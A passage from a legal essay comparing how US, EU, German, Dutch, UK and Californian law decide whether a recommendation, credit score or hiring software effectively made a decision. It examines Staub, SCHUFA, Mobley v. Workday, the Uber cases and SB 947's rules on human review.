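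This is why a recommendation can still influence decisions even if a superior occasionally rejects it. He can take the advice seriously and still find that something else outweighs it. Suppose an assistant manager in a shop interviews applicants for her shift, and her area manager hires 14 of the 20 she favours and 2 of the 20 she opposes. He has gone against her eight times, but her support still raises an applicant's chance of being hired from 10% to 70%. In another shop, the area manager hires every applicant, so the assistant manager's advice makes no difference even though he never rejects anyone she favours.

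The first area manager and his assistant may like the same applicants, so a hiring log cannot show how often he relied on her, which is the regulation's third factor. Testimony about why he rejected some of her candidates could help. If he says he had no budget for a sixth cashier, the rejection reveals little about how much he respected her judgment.

The regulation's three factors do not include the labour board's test of whether superiors investigate independently. If the area manager interviews every finalist himself, the assistant manager's recommendations may well fail the board's test and still have particular weight under the regulation. She could then be ineligible for overtime pay but still able to vote for a union.

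### Sole cause, proximate cause and particular weight

The Seventh Circuit's old rule, the rule in *Staub* and the overtime regulation differ in how much influence they require and in how they treat a final decider's own inquiry.

| Rule | Influence required | What the final decider's own inquiry does |
|---|---|---|
| Sole cause (Seventh Circuit before *Staub*) | She relied blindly on the recommender | Defeats the claim if she looked into the relevant facts and used other sources |
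| Proximate cause (*Staub*) | The recommender's act was a direct cause, possibly one of several | Defeats the claim if it led her to act for unrelated reasons |
| Particular weight (overtime) | Superiors regularly seek and rely on such recommendations | Is not a listed factor |

A hypothetical example shows how far apart these thresholds are. Suppose a hostile supervisor reports 100 employees to get them fired, and the personnel director dismisses 90 of them. Without the reports, she would have dismissed 30 of them. If no report saved anyone's job, 60 of the 90 dismissals, or two-thirds, would not have happened without the reports.

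If the director always checked the facts with one other witness, the sole-cause rule would probably protect the employer in all 90 cases. Under *Staub*, each dismissed employee could argue that the report was a proximate cause. The employer could still win by proving that it would have dismissed him anyway, but that is true in only 30 of the 90 cases. If it were true in 60, the employer's defence would look much better. A court would also want evidence about the particular employee, since no real employer knows these figures and an average cannot show whether he would have been dismissed without the report.

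For overtime purposes, a supervisor's reports would probably carry particular weight under either assumption if 90% of them led to dismissal and reporting was a regular part of her job. The regulation concerns how an organisation usually acts, which an outsider can partly reconstruct by counting how often dismissals follow reports. *Staub* requires an explanation of one dismissal, and the termination notice, the file and the testimony of the people involved are better evidence for that than a count.

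### When the final decider has a duty to consider the case

A private manager may generally sign a dismissal without reading it if her employer lets her. But some public officials have a legal duty to consider the case themselves, so a court may have to ask whether they did, regardless of how much influence the recommender had.

*Morgan v. United States* (1936) arose when the Secretary of Agriculture capped the rates that agencies selling livestock at stockyards could charge. The statute required a hearing first. As the Supreme Court later recounted, the agencies alleged that the Secretary had not heard or read the evidence, had not considered their arguments, and had learned about the case only by consulting his department's employees. A lower court struck out these allegations, but the Supreme Court reinstated them on the principle that the one who decides must hear. It also held that the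 Secretary's own account of his procedure was not conclusive.

The Secretary could hear a case in this sense without sitting in the room. Subordinates could collect and analyse the evidence, as long as he considered it before deciding. He testified that he had dipped into the bulky record and had taken home the agencies' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument to read. The Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1938) nevertheless held the order void for lack of a full hearing, because the agencies had never had a proper chance to learn the government's claims and answer them. But the justices also remarked that it was not a court's function to probe the Secretary's mental processes.

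The Supreme Court turned that remark into a firm rule in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), after lawyers questioned the Secretary at length about how he studied the record and consulted his staff. The Court held that this questioning should never have happened and compared the Secretary to a judge, who may not be questioned that way either. It has since allowed exceptions, notably when there is a strong showing of bad faith.

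An official must consider the case personally, but a challenger can rarely ask whether he did. There are good reasons for this restriction, since officials who had to defend their reasoning under oath after every order would have little time for anything else. But it means that anyone who suspects a federal official of rubber-stamping has to rely mainly on documents, which the official's staff may also have drafted.

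Federal trial judges (district judges) have a more specific duty when they refer a matter to a magistrate judge, a more junior judicial officer who holds hearings and recommends rulings. If a party objects to part of the recommendation, the district judge must make a "de novo determination" of that part, meaning she decides it afresh.

In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), a man facing a firearms charge wanted to keep incriminating statements he had made to police officers and federal agents out of his trial. A magistrate heard the witnesses and recommended against him. The district judge accepted the recommendation without hearing the disputed testimony himself. The Supreme Court upheld this because the statute requires the judge to make a fresh determination, which he can do from the record without holding a new hearing.

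Rejecting a magistrate's view of who told the truth is harder. Justice Powell, who dissented in part, noted that the majority saw "serious questions" when a judge rejects a magistrate's credibility findings, but found no error in accepting them. He disagreed about the acceptance in this case. In a Ninth Circuit opinion on Leagle, Judge Bea described a practice that has since become well established in that circuit and most others. Before a trial, a district judge who wants to reject credibility findings that favour a criminal defendant must first hold a new evidentiary hearing.

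This protects defendants from a judge who never saw the witnesses. It also makes disagreeing with the magistrate more work than agreeing, so a district judge with doubts and a full calendar has a reason to go along.

Courts rarely look closely at whether the judge made a fresh determination. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Ramos* (2023), a district judge had stated that he reviewed the record de novo, found no merit in the defendant's objections and adopted the magistrate judge's report in full. The defendant called this a "bare assertion". The panel held that it was enough, because appeals courts presume that district judges have done the review they say they did, even when the order doesn't address a particular objection. The ruling therefore doesn't show what the judge read. In 1936, the Secretary of Agriculture's account of his own procedure had received less trust.

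The presumption is harder to maintain when the judge lacked the materials. The Fifth Circuit (1983) sent a case back because the district court's approval of a magistrate's report did not appear to be de novo review. It ordered a new review based on the "now-available transcript" of the hearing, which implies that the district judge had ruled without one. In other settings, an outsider can also check whether the final decider received the evidence, since someone who never received it cannot have weighed it. Delivery dates are easier to establish than what the decider was thinking.

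### Workday and the software that recommends

*Staub* requires a recommender with a motive, which hiring software does not have. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* instead rely on disparate impact, claiming that a hiring practice excludes protected groups at a higher rate, whatever anyone intended. They also claim that Workday, which sells the software, is liable as an agent of the employers that use it.

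Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued Workday in 2023 after what he said were 80 to 100 rejections through its system, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The court dismissed his first complaint but let him amend it. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that he argued Workday was an employment agency or, failing that, an indirect employer or an employer's agent, and that the EEOC filed a brief supporting him.

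In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the employment-agency theory and the claim of intentional discrimination, but allowed the agent theory to proceed. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, she found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional functions of rejecting and advancing candidates. Her ruling relied heavily on how automated the software was and how much decision-making authority it had. This resembles the idea of delegation in *Vance*, with a software company in place of the colleague whose advice the manager follows. But a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so Mobley did not yet have to prove any delegation.

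On 16 May 2025 Lin conditionally certified the age-discrimination claims for a group believed to include millions of applicants, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Conditional certification lets a plaintiff notify people in a similar position so that they can join. They had until 7 March 2026 to do so, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from Mobley's lawyers.

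Lin's reason was that Mobley had alleged a single policy affecting the whole group. Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action* describes that policy as the use of Workday's AI recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". These functions can give the software different amounts of control. Software that screens out an applicant rejects her itself. If it instead ranks her 480th out of 500, a recruiter can still scroll down to her name, but the ranking has the same effect as a rejection if recruiters never scroll that far.

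Customers also differ in how they use the software. According to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, some can switch features on or off. After the parties exchange evidence, Workday may argue that the applicants' situations differ too much for one collective case.

Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* covers Lin's order of 22 June 2026. By then, three other plaintiffs had joined Mobley. Lin allowed claims under California law to continue because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. She also kept one plaintiff's disability claim, which alleges that the software uses stand-ins for disability; ITPro gives the example of gaps in employment history. She dismissed a new race claim because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.

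Even after that order, no court had found that the software discriminated or that employers had really handed their decisions to it. Workday told ITPro that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". The customers' formal power to overrule the software is unlikely to settle whether they really have that control. Workday's account would be much more credible if recruiters regularly read and advanced applicants whom the software had ranked low than if they opened only the top of the list. The EU Court of Justice had already faced a similar dispute over a credit score in *SCHUFA*.

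## When courts and regulators treat an automated score as the decision

*SCHUFA* depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

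### Why the word "solely" invites a token human

This right works as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as *SCHUFA*. A company may make a solely automated decision only if a contract with the person requires it, legislation authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. The person is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

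The GDPR's ban and duty to explain apply only to decisions that are solely automated. Suppose a lender's software turns down 400 applications a day, and an employee clicks "confirm" on each one. In an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds per application. If her clicks count as human decision-making, the lender can avoid both rules by employing her. Article 22 does not specify how much she has to do. It also does not directly require a human reviewer, although the EU AI Act does for some systems.

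A business can also rely on a human reviewer at another company. When one firm calculates a score and a second firm employs the person who acts on it, each can say the other made the decision.

### The credit agency that said banks decide

SCHUFA is a private German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to pay what they owe. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics, assumes the person will behave as the group has, and sends the resulting score to banks and other businesses.

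A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score (85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023) and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

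OQ went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden after the data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. The court doubted SCHUFA's account because it thought the score normally determined whether and how a lender would deal with someone. In 2021 it asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

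The CJEU held that the word "decision" was broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. The calculation was also solely automated, since everyone agreed that SCHUFA was profiling people by computer. Article 22 also requires a significant effect on the person, and the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse loans to consumers with poor scores "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 where the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit.

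This reasoning changes whose involvement can keep a decision outside Article 22. If the bank's refusal is the decision, a loan officer who studies the file may be enough. But if the score is the decision, her review comes too late, because SCHUFA's computers have already produced the score. Her lending decisions are then evidence of how much the score affects the outcome. The more often she lends to people with poor scores, the harder it is to argue that the score determines the outcome.

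The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA. The bank generally could not explain the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. This is a good reason to define "decision" broadly, but it is not evidence that banks defer to scores.

### What "almost all cases" can prove

The CJEU did not test the finding about refusals, because when a national court refers a question, that court establishes the facts and the CJEU interprets EU law. The judgment gives no count of loan applications and cites no bank's records. Verfassungsblog concludes that the national court's finding made the score a decision.

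Even if the finding is accurate, it isn't enough to measure the score's causal effect, because it covers what happens to applicants with poor scores but not what would have happened to the same applicants with good ones. People with poor scores may also have low incomes or several existing loans, and a careful bank might have refused many of them without seeing a SCHUFA score.

The Wiesbaden court partly addressed this problem. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports the court's observation that a poor score almost always led to refusal, even when the loan otherwise looked worthwhile. This is much better evidence than the refusal rate because it concerns applicants the bank had other reasons to accept. The CJEU did not repeat this point in its answer.

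The finding also covers only refusals. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a poor score but still check the income of everyone with a good one, in which case the score would decide refusals but not approvals. That is enough for OQ's complaint, which is about a refusal.

The English text of the judgment left some doubt about how much influence a score needs to count as the decision. The CJEU used "determining role" in its reasoning but "draws strongly", which sounds weaker, in its formal answer. The language of the case was German, and German accounts of the ruling use *maßgeblich* for both phrases. That word can mean "decisive" or merely "significant", so the German text is ambiguous too.

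Verfassungsblog notes that the same score could count as a decision if a bank uses it as a cut-off, but not if the bank weighs it with other information. The GDPR requires a credit agency to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not yet know how each client will use the score. The article suggests treating every credit score as a decision, and cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the recipient uses them. Such a rule would remove the need to establish who decided, but it would impose the same duties even when a bank barely looked at the score.

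### German courts disagree about proof

After the CJEU ruling, people across Germany sued SCHUFA. Some wanted it to stop calculating their scores by computer alone, others wanted damages, and many wanted to know how it had calculated the scores. The courts had to decide whether a claimant must prove that the score determined a particular refusal, or whether it was enough that scores usually determine refusals.

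PayTechLaw describes three regional courts that made things easier for claimants. The Leipzig court took the broadest view in 2024, holding that an abstract risk of determining influence was enough. It prohibited SCHUFA from calculating and passing on the claimant's score automatically.

In March 2025 the court in Bamberg inferred that the score was clearly a determining criterion, based on letters from banks and businesses' payments for scores. It accepted that the score need not be the only reason for a decision, and it awarded €1,000 in damages. The letters could be strong evidence, depending on what they said. The payments are weaker evidence, because a bank may pay for information that it treats as one consideration among many.

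A month later, the court in Bayreuth presumed that SCHUFA's score played a determining role, because SCHUFA is central to the credit market, and gave SCHUFA the chance to disprove this. The claimant had documented several refusals, some of which mentioned the score. The court reasoned that in highly automated mass-market business, a negative SCHUFA result nearly always leads to refusal, although other factors may count when the loan is large. SCHUFA did not rebut the presumption, and the court awarded €3,000 for several violations. SCHUFA announced that it would appeal all three judgments.

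Higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg required more. OLG München's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025) concerned a claimant who wanted to stop SCHUFA from scoring him automatically. According to the order's headnote, he could not rely on Article 22 without showing concretely that a business had based a decision about him solely, or at least decisively, on the score.

The Nuremberg claimant sought at least €5,000 and an end to fully automated scoring, according to OLG Nürnberg's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025). PayTechLaw reports that the court also required specific proof that the score had determined the individual decision. The headnote to another 2025 ruling, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), states that a mere possibility or abstract danger of influence is not enough, rejecting Leipzig's approach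 almost word for word.

The higher courts had a sound textual argument, because the CJEU made its answer conditional on the recipient drawing strongly on the score and did not presume that all recipients do. But the CJEU relied on a finding about banks in general and did not ask whether OQ's own lender had refused her because of the score. Both groups of German courts could therefore cite the same judgment. The US overtime rules and *Staub* differ in much the same way.

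PayTechLaw reports another argument against presuming that the score plays a determining role. German law requires lenders to consider matters such as income and assets as well as the score. This is fairly weak evidence of what lenders do. As with the three approvals in OQ Chemicals' promotion policy, a legal duty to consider income does not prove that anyone did. The duty is also less clear for very small loans and "buy now, pay later" purchases, where the argument for a determining role is probably strongest.

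Another appeal order, *Kein Anspruch auf Erstellung eines automatisierten Scorewertes* (2025), went further. Its headnote describes calculating a score as a purely internal matter that has no outside effect and that Article 22 does not prohibit. That is hard to reconcile with *SCHUFA*, where the CJEU refused to treat calculating a score as mere preparation if the recipient draws strongly on it. The order's other point is easier to defend, that a court cannot easily prohibit all automated scoring in advance if each case depends on how a particular business used the score.

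German courts have disagreed about when people are entitled to an explanation of their scores, though not neatly along the line between lower and higher courts. In April 2025, the Munich regional court LG München II dismissed a claim in *Endurteil v. 04.04.2025* (2025), whose headnote rules out a right to an explanation of the scoring logic when there is no automated decision. But that same year, the higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell four people how it had weighted the factors in their scores.

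Two years after the CJEU answered its question, the Wiesbaden court had still not delivered its final judgment in OQ's case, according to PayTechLaw. That judgment could have helped by setting out the evidence behind the court's finding.

### A score followed by a refusal

On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, overturned the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against SCHUFA. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Wann Sie eine Erklärung für Ihren Score verlangen können* (2026), the Dresden court had ordered SCHUFA to reveal its weightings without finding out whether any business's decision had depended largely on a score.

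The Federal Court of Justice held that claimants must in principle prove that the score was decisive, but it made the proof much easier. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, the court presumes this once a claimant shows that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that the business made an unfavourable decision around the same time, such as refusing a loan. The court expressly disagreed with higher regional courts that had required more proof. SCHUFA can still rebut the presumption, according to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026).

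Suppose a phone company refuses a customer a contract two days after receiving her score, and its letter gives no reason. Under the Leipzig court's approach, she would not have needed the letter. In Munich or Nuremberg, she would probably have lost because she could not show why the company refused her. Under the new ruling, the letter and its date are enough initially, and SCHUFA then has to explain why the score was not decisive. The ruling concerned the right to information about scoring, so a court could still treat a request for damages or a ban differently.

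The timing is weak evidence that the score caused the refusal. A bank might request a score for each of 1,000 applicants and refuse 200 of them, 120 because of the score and 80 because their income is too low. All 200 would be refused soon after SCHUFA sent a score, so they would all benefit from the presumption that the score caused the refusal, though it would be wrong for 80 of them. If a bank requested scores but ignored them, the presumption would be wrong for every refused applicant.

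The better argument for the presumption is that applicants have no access to the bank's reasons. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), the Berlin lawyer Beata Hubrig describes banks referring customers to SCHUFA, which replied that it supplied a non-binding probability and the bank decided. She calls the new presumption a lightning-and-thunder rule. If SCHUFA sends a score (the lightning) and a refusal follows closely (the thunder), the court presumes that the score triggered the refusal. SCHUFA does not have the bank's files either, but it has a business relationship with the bank and may be able to get an explanation more easily than a rejected customer can.

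SCHUFA could make some rebuttals using only its own records. If it had sent the bank an excellent score, the refusal probably had another cause. A bank file showing that the applicant's income was below the bank's published minimum would also be good evidence. A general statement that employees consider all the circumstances would be much less useful, because a bank could say this regardless of what its employees did.

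Lenders now have a reason to create that kind of statement. PayTechLaw warns that using the score as a knock-out criterion could trigger Article 22. It advises businesses that don't want the score to play a determining role to show that they assessed the whole case, possibly by documenting human involvement. A lender could follow this advice by assessing each application in full, or by just adding a comment box that employees fill in after seeing the score. An outsider would therefore learn more from cases in which employees approved people with poor scores than from the comments.

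The ruling disappointed privacy campaigners. Martin Baumann, a lawyer at the privacy organisation Noyb, says in Berliner Morgenpost's *Experte sagt, was die BGH-Entscheidung für Verbraucher bedeutet* that the ruling erodes the right to information, because people must first show that a score has significantly harmed them. Hubrig similarly objects that people cannot inspect the weightings until they have already lost the loan or flat. Both object to how late the explanation comes, but the ruling still helps anyone who already has a refusal letter. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) adds that the court found SCHUFA's 2023 explanations inadequate. The Dresden court must now establish whether the four claimants suffered a disadvantage around the time SCHUFA sent their scores.

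### Germany writes a rule for scores

Germany's parliament has since made the question less important for credit scores. The CJEU had repeated the Wiesbaden court's serious doubts that section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which regulated the use of scores, could authorise SCHUFA to make automated decisions. Unless a statute, a contract or consent allowed it, a score that played a determining role would be illegal.

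In early 2024 the government proposed a new section 37a to fill the gap, but its coalition ended before parliament passed the bill, as the news site netzpolitik recounts in *Neuer Schufa-Score*. The next government revived the section in a consumer credit bill. The industry association Bitkom (2026) supported the aim of legal certainty after *SCHUFA* but said in February that the draft would not achieve it.

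Parliament passed the section, which takes effect on 20 November 2026. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026), it replaces section 31 and bars the use of age, sex, names, addresses, social-media data and payments into or out of bank accounts in credit scores. Any other data used must be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method. inSüdthüringen's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* reports that credit agencies must also tell people on request which scores they calculated in the previous twelve months, what data they used and which criteria had the most influence.

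If section 37a is valid under EU law, a score can lawfully be the decision. A credit agency would then have less to gain from insisting that banks make the decision. Commentators disagree about whether people will still have to show that the score played a determining role to get an explanation. Reuters reports that the new right does not depend on a refused loan or tenancy, while Hubrig expects the new rule to keep this requirement because it follows the GDPR closely.

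### Uber's reviewers and Ola's scores

Unlike the human in SCHUFA's case, who worked for another company, Uber's human reviewers were its own employees. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its systems flagged possible fraud. It argued that a specialist risk team had examined the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether the reviewers had really reviewed anything.

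Uber could show that it had a team and a procedure. But the appeal court considered the human involvement little more than symbolic, because Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nothing showed that any of them had talked to the drivers before Uber deactivated their accounts.

Talking to the driver matters for the same reason that phoning the customer would have mattered in DirecTV's disciplinary cases. A driver accused of faking trips might have an explanation that is missing from Uber's data, such as a passenger who kept cancelling. An employee who looks only at the data that triggered the alert can confirm that the software applied its rule, but will struggle to tell whether the alert was wrong. An employee with the route and the passenger's messages might find the mistake without talking to the driver. Uber could have strengthened its case with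 examples of alerts that its staff had rejected.

The burden of proof also mattered, because each tribunal resolved doubt against the company that had to prove its case. The NLRB assumed that DirecTV's extra levels of management investigated independently, while the Dutch court would not assume this of Uber's reviewers. An extra layer of review is therefore weak evidence on its own.

The same court ruled on Ola, a rival ride-hailing company whose systems used fraud scores and earnings profiles when allocating rides. Software has to offer a ride within seconds, so a human can hardly review each offer first. The parties argued instead about whether the effect on drivers was significant enough for Article 22 to apply. Losing a single ride may cost a driver very little, but a low profile that affects every offer can reduce the driver's income for months. The court sided with the drivers and required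 Ola to explain more about how its systems worked.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. The lender's refusals could therefore still count as solely automated, even though an employee clicks "confirm" every 72 seconds. Whoever assesses her involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. A score's influence on the outcome is therefore relevant, but the law sets no threshold for how much influence is too much.

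The UK also relaxed the rules that apply when a decision counts as automated. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, describes a move from prohibiting most significant automated decisions to allowing them with safeguards. Restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. A company that admits its software decides can therefore usually keep using the software, as long as it informs people and lets them respond, reach a human and contest the decision. The company still saves money and trouble if it can persuade the regulator that its managers decide.

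In its guidance on meaningful human involvement, the ICO considers whether the reviewer can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. An outsider can look for different evidence on each point.

Timing is the easiest factor to check. If a bank's software freezes an account at midnight and an employee reads the file the next morning, she may correct a mistake, but she was not involved in the original decision. System logs can show the order of events, so no one has to judge how carefully she worked.

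An employee can have the technical power to change an outcome without the discretion to use it. For example, she may have a button that reverses a refusal and an instruction never to use it for scores below 600. That instruction may appear in a written procedure. If it is unwritten, a manager's reaction to the last employee who broke it would be better evidence.

A reviewer's competence depends on the case as well as the person. A loan officer with twenty years' experience can judge an applicant's payslips, but she may be unable to challenge a score if she cannot see what went into it. Uber's failure to explain what its reviewers knew would also count against it here.

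A reviewer can meet all of these criteria and still approve everything unread, as the ICO's recruiting manager nearly did with the red candidates. Evidence of whether a reviewer actually decided has to come from her conduct, because authority and competence show only that she was able to.

The same definition applies to the police and other law-enforcement bodies under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, but whether it is met can be harder to check. An authority may withhold the usual safeguards when necessary, for example to protect an investigation, if it reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. The person affected may not learn that an automated decision exists, so she cannot ask what the human did. The Act also lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, specify that certain kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement.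 Such a regulation would determine how the law classifies a case without changing how anyone reviews it.

The ICO issued its updated guidance in March 2026 as a draft for consultation. It said it would consider the responses in its final policy decisions and publish a revised impact assessment with the final version. The draft is therefore good evidence of how the regulator understands the new law, but less reliable as a settled test.

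The draft assessment also shows that reported rates of automated decision-making depend on how companies classify their systems. The ICO cites a government survey in which 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of the large firms among them, reported automated decision-making in 2024. It notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" instead, and infers that automated decisions are rare because people remain involved. That inference assumes the involvement is meaningful. In another survey the ICO cites, 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking, but SCHUFA's customers could have given the same answers while refusing almost everyone with a poor score.

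## What statutes require a human reviewer to do

An employer that says it checks its software's output may mean almost anything by "checks", but some recent laws specify what a reviewer must look at or be able to do. A regulator can compare those requirements with what happened.

California's SB 947 is the most detailed of these laws for employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. He had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026).

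### California's rule for discipline and dismissal

SB 947 covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human discretion, as the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) shows. An attendance tracker can qualify as easily as a chatbot. When an employer disciplines or dismisses someone, its duties depend on how heavily it relied on the software:

- It must not rely solely on the software.
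- If it relies primarily on the software's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision.
- If it cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, it must not use that output for the decision.

The ban on sole reliance deals with the simplest cases. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) describes a California software developer whose employer's system fired him because of an error in its data. The system locked him out of the office and his workstation without human intervention, and he missed three weeks of paid work before the employer fixed the mistake. A regulator could prove a breach like this by showing that the system locked him out before anyone opened his file.

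Most employers that use AI for employment decisions probably also involve a person. The union federation that sponsored the bill cited a survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and 20% of those managers let it decide without human input. If the survey is accurate, the ban on sole reliance would cover 12% of all the managers surveyed. The duty to corroborate matters more for the 48% who used AI with some human input.

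An employer that relied primarily on software must also give the employee a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the software and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It does not have to name the reviewer or describe what they read.

California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce SB 947, and each violation carries a $500 civil penalty. The law does not itself let employees sue, although the National Law Review notes that some may try to enforce it through another state law that lets workers pursue Labor Code penalties.

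Once whoever brings the case shows that the employer used software to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules on review and notice. Doubt therefore counts against the employer, as it did against Uber in Amsterdam. But the burden-of-proof clause refers, apparently by mistake, to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although lawmakers had replaced "deactivation" (cutting off a gig worker) in the main duties. The National Law Review reads the clause as covering dismissals, which is probably what lawmakers intended, but an employer could argue otherwise.

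### An absence flag that counts protected leave

Suppose a warehouse's attendance software recommends dismissing anyone with more than six absences in 90 days, and it flags a man who has nine. Four of those days were legally protected family leave. The software counted his absences correctly, but its recommendation was wrong because the personnel department had recorded the leave in a separate system.

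If the software sends the dismissal letter itself, the employer has relied solely on the software. A manager might instead open the attendance log, count nine absences and confirm the dismissal. SB 947 lets a reviewer use the data that went into the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information". The word "or" suggests that the manager needs no information beyond the log.

The employee can reply that the reviewer must corroborate "the decision", and the log supports only the number of absences. Nine absences justify dismissal only if all nine count against him, and the log does not show whether they do. His reading of the statute is the better one, but the statute elsewhere refers to corroborating the output, so a court could accept the manager's check.

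A manager who opens the leave records will find that only five absences count. She should conclude that the output is misleading, and the employer then cannot use it. But this part of the ban depends on what the reviewer "has concluded", and a manager who never opens the records will not conclude that anything is missing. An employer may therefore be safer under this rule if its reviewers look at less.

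The man may still have a claim under leave law, and SB 947 separately forbids using software to violate employment law. To judge whether the review itself was adequate, a regulator could check whether the leave records existed that day, whether the manager had access to them, and whether she opened them before the letter went out.

### Rereading the system's own data

The June 2026 version of the bill would have settled the point about the log by requiring a human reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation" and compile supporting information. Successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers later deleted those words and added the permission to use the system's own data. They also changed the notice that would have told the employee a reviewer had investigated independently.

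The publicity from the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, changed too. His office promised "independent verification" in *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, its press release about the first Senate vote, but only "verification" when the bill finally passed. A court could reasonably treat the deletion as evidence that the law does not require an independent investigation.

Employers' advisers read the final wording differently. The National Law Review describes a human using the same information as the software to corroborate the decision. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) says a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. Reviewing all of these is sensible, but the article overstates the duty, because the statute says only that supporting information "may include"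 them.

Under the labour board's test for effective recommendations, a manager who only rereads the software's inputs would probably not count as having investigated independently, like the managers at Lakepointe who went back to the nurse and accepted her account. Still, rereading can catch some errors. The privacy committee's analysis describes AI cameras in delivery vans that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer who watched the footage, which is part of the system's own data, could see the other car, but one who read only the list of violations would miss it.

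Rereading can therefore reveal that software misinterpreted good data, but is much less likely to reveal that the data are wrong or incomplete. The software developer's employer had an error in its records and the warehouse had a gap in its attendance log, so a reviewer in either case needed information from another source.

Lawmakers also reduced what the employee can find out. Under the June version, an employee who asked for his data would have received the software's output, any other information the employer used in the decision, and the name of the software's vendor. The final law entitles him only to a "meaningful, objective description" of his data that the software used. He could learn that the software counted his absences, but he has no right under SB 947 to learn whether the manager consulted anything else.

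SB 947 does not require employers to keep a record of the review either. But separate civil-rights regulations in California require them to keep automated-decision data and other relevant employment records for four years, according to a letter opposing the bill from the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group. An employer that carries the burden of proof would be unwise to keep less than those regulations require.

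### What "primarily" might mean

The statute does not define "primarily", although the duty to corroborate and the notice both depend on that word. The Business Software Alliance, which had an interest in defeating the bill because its members include Workday, pointed this out before the final vote.

Suppose the warehouse employs 1,000 people and the software flags 50 of them for dismissal. A manager considers only those 50 and dismisses 20. She rejected 60% of the recommendations, so the employer could say that it relied mainly on her judgment. But she never considered the other 950 workers, because the software had already excluded them. It is unclear from the word "primarily" whether the software's choice of 50 or the manager's choice of 20 is the one that matters.

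If the manager interviews witnesses and reads the personnel file, the employer can argue that it relied primarily on her findings and so owes the employee no notice. If she adds nothing, primary reliance on the AI's output is easier to prove, but the employer has probably also failed to corroborate the decision. An employer therefore has a reason to deny primary reliance whether or not its reviews are thorough.

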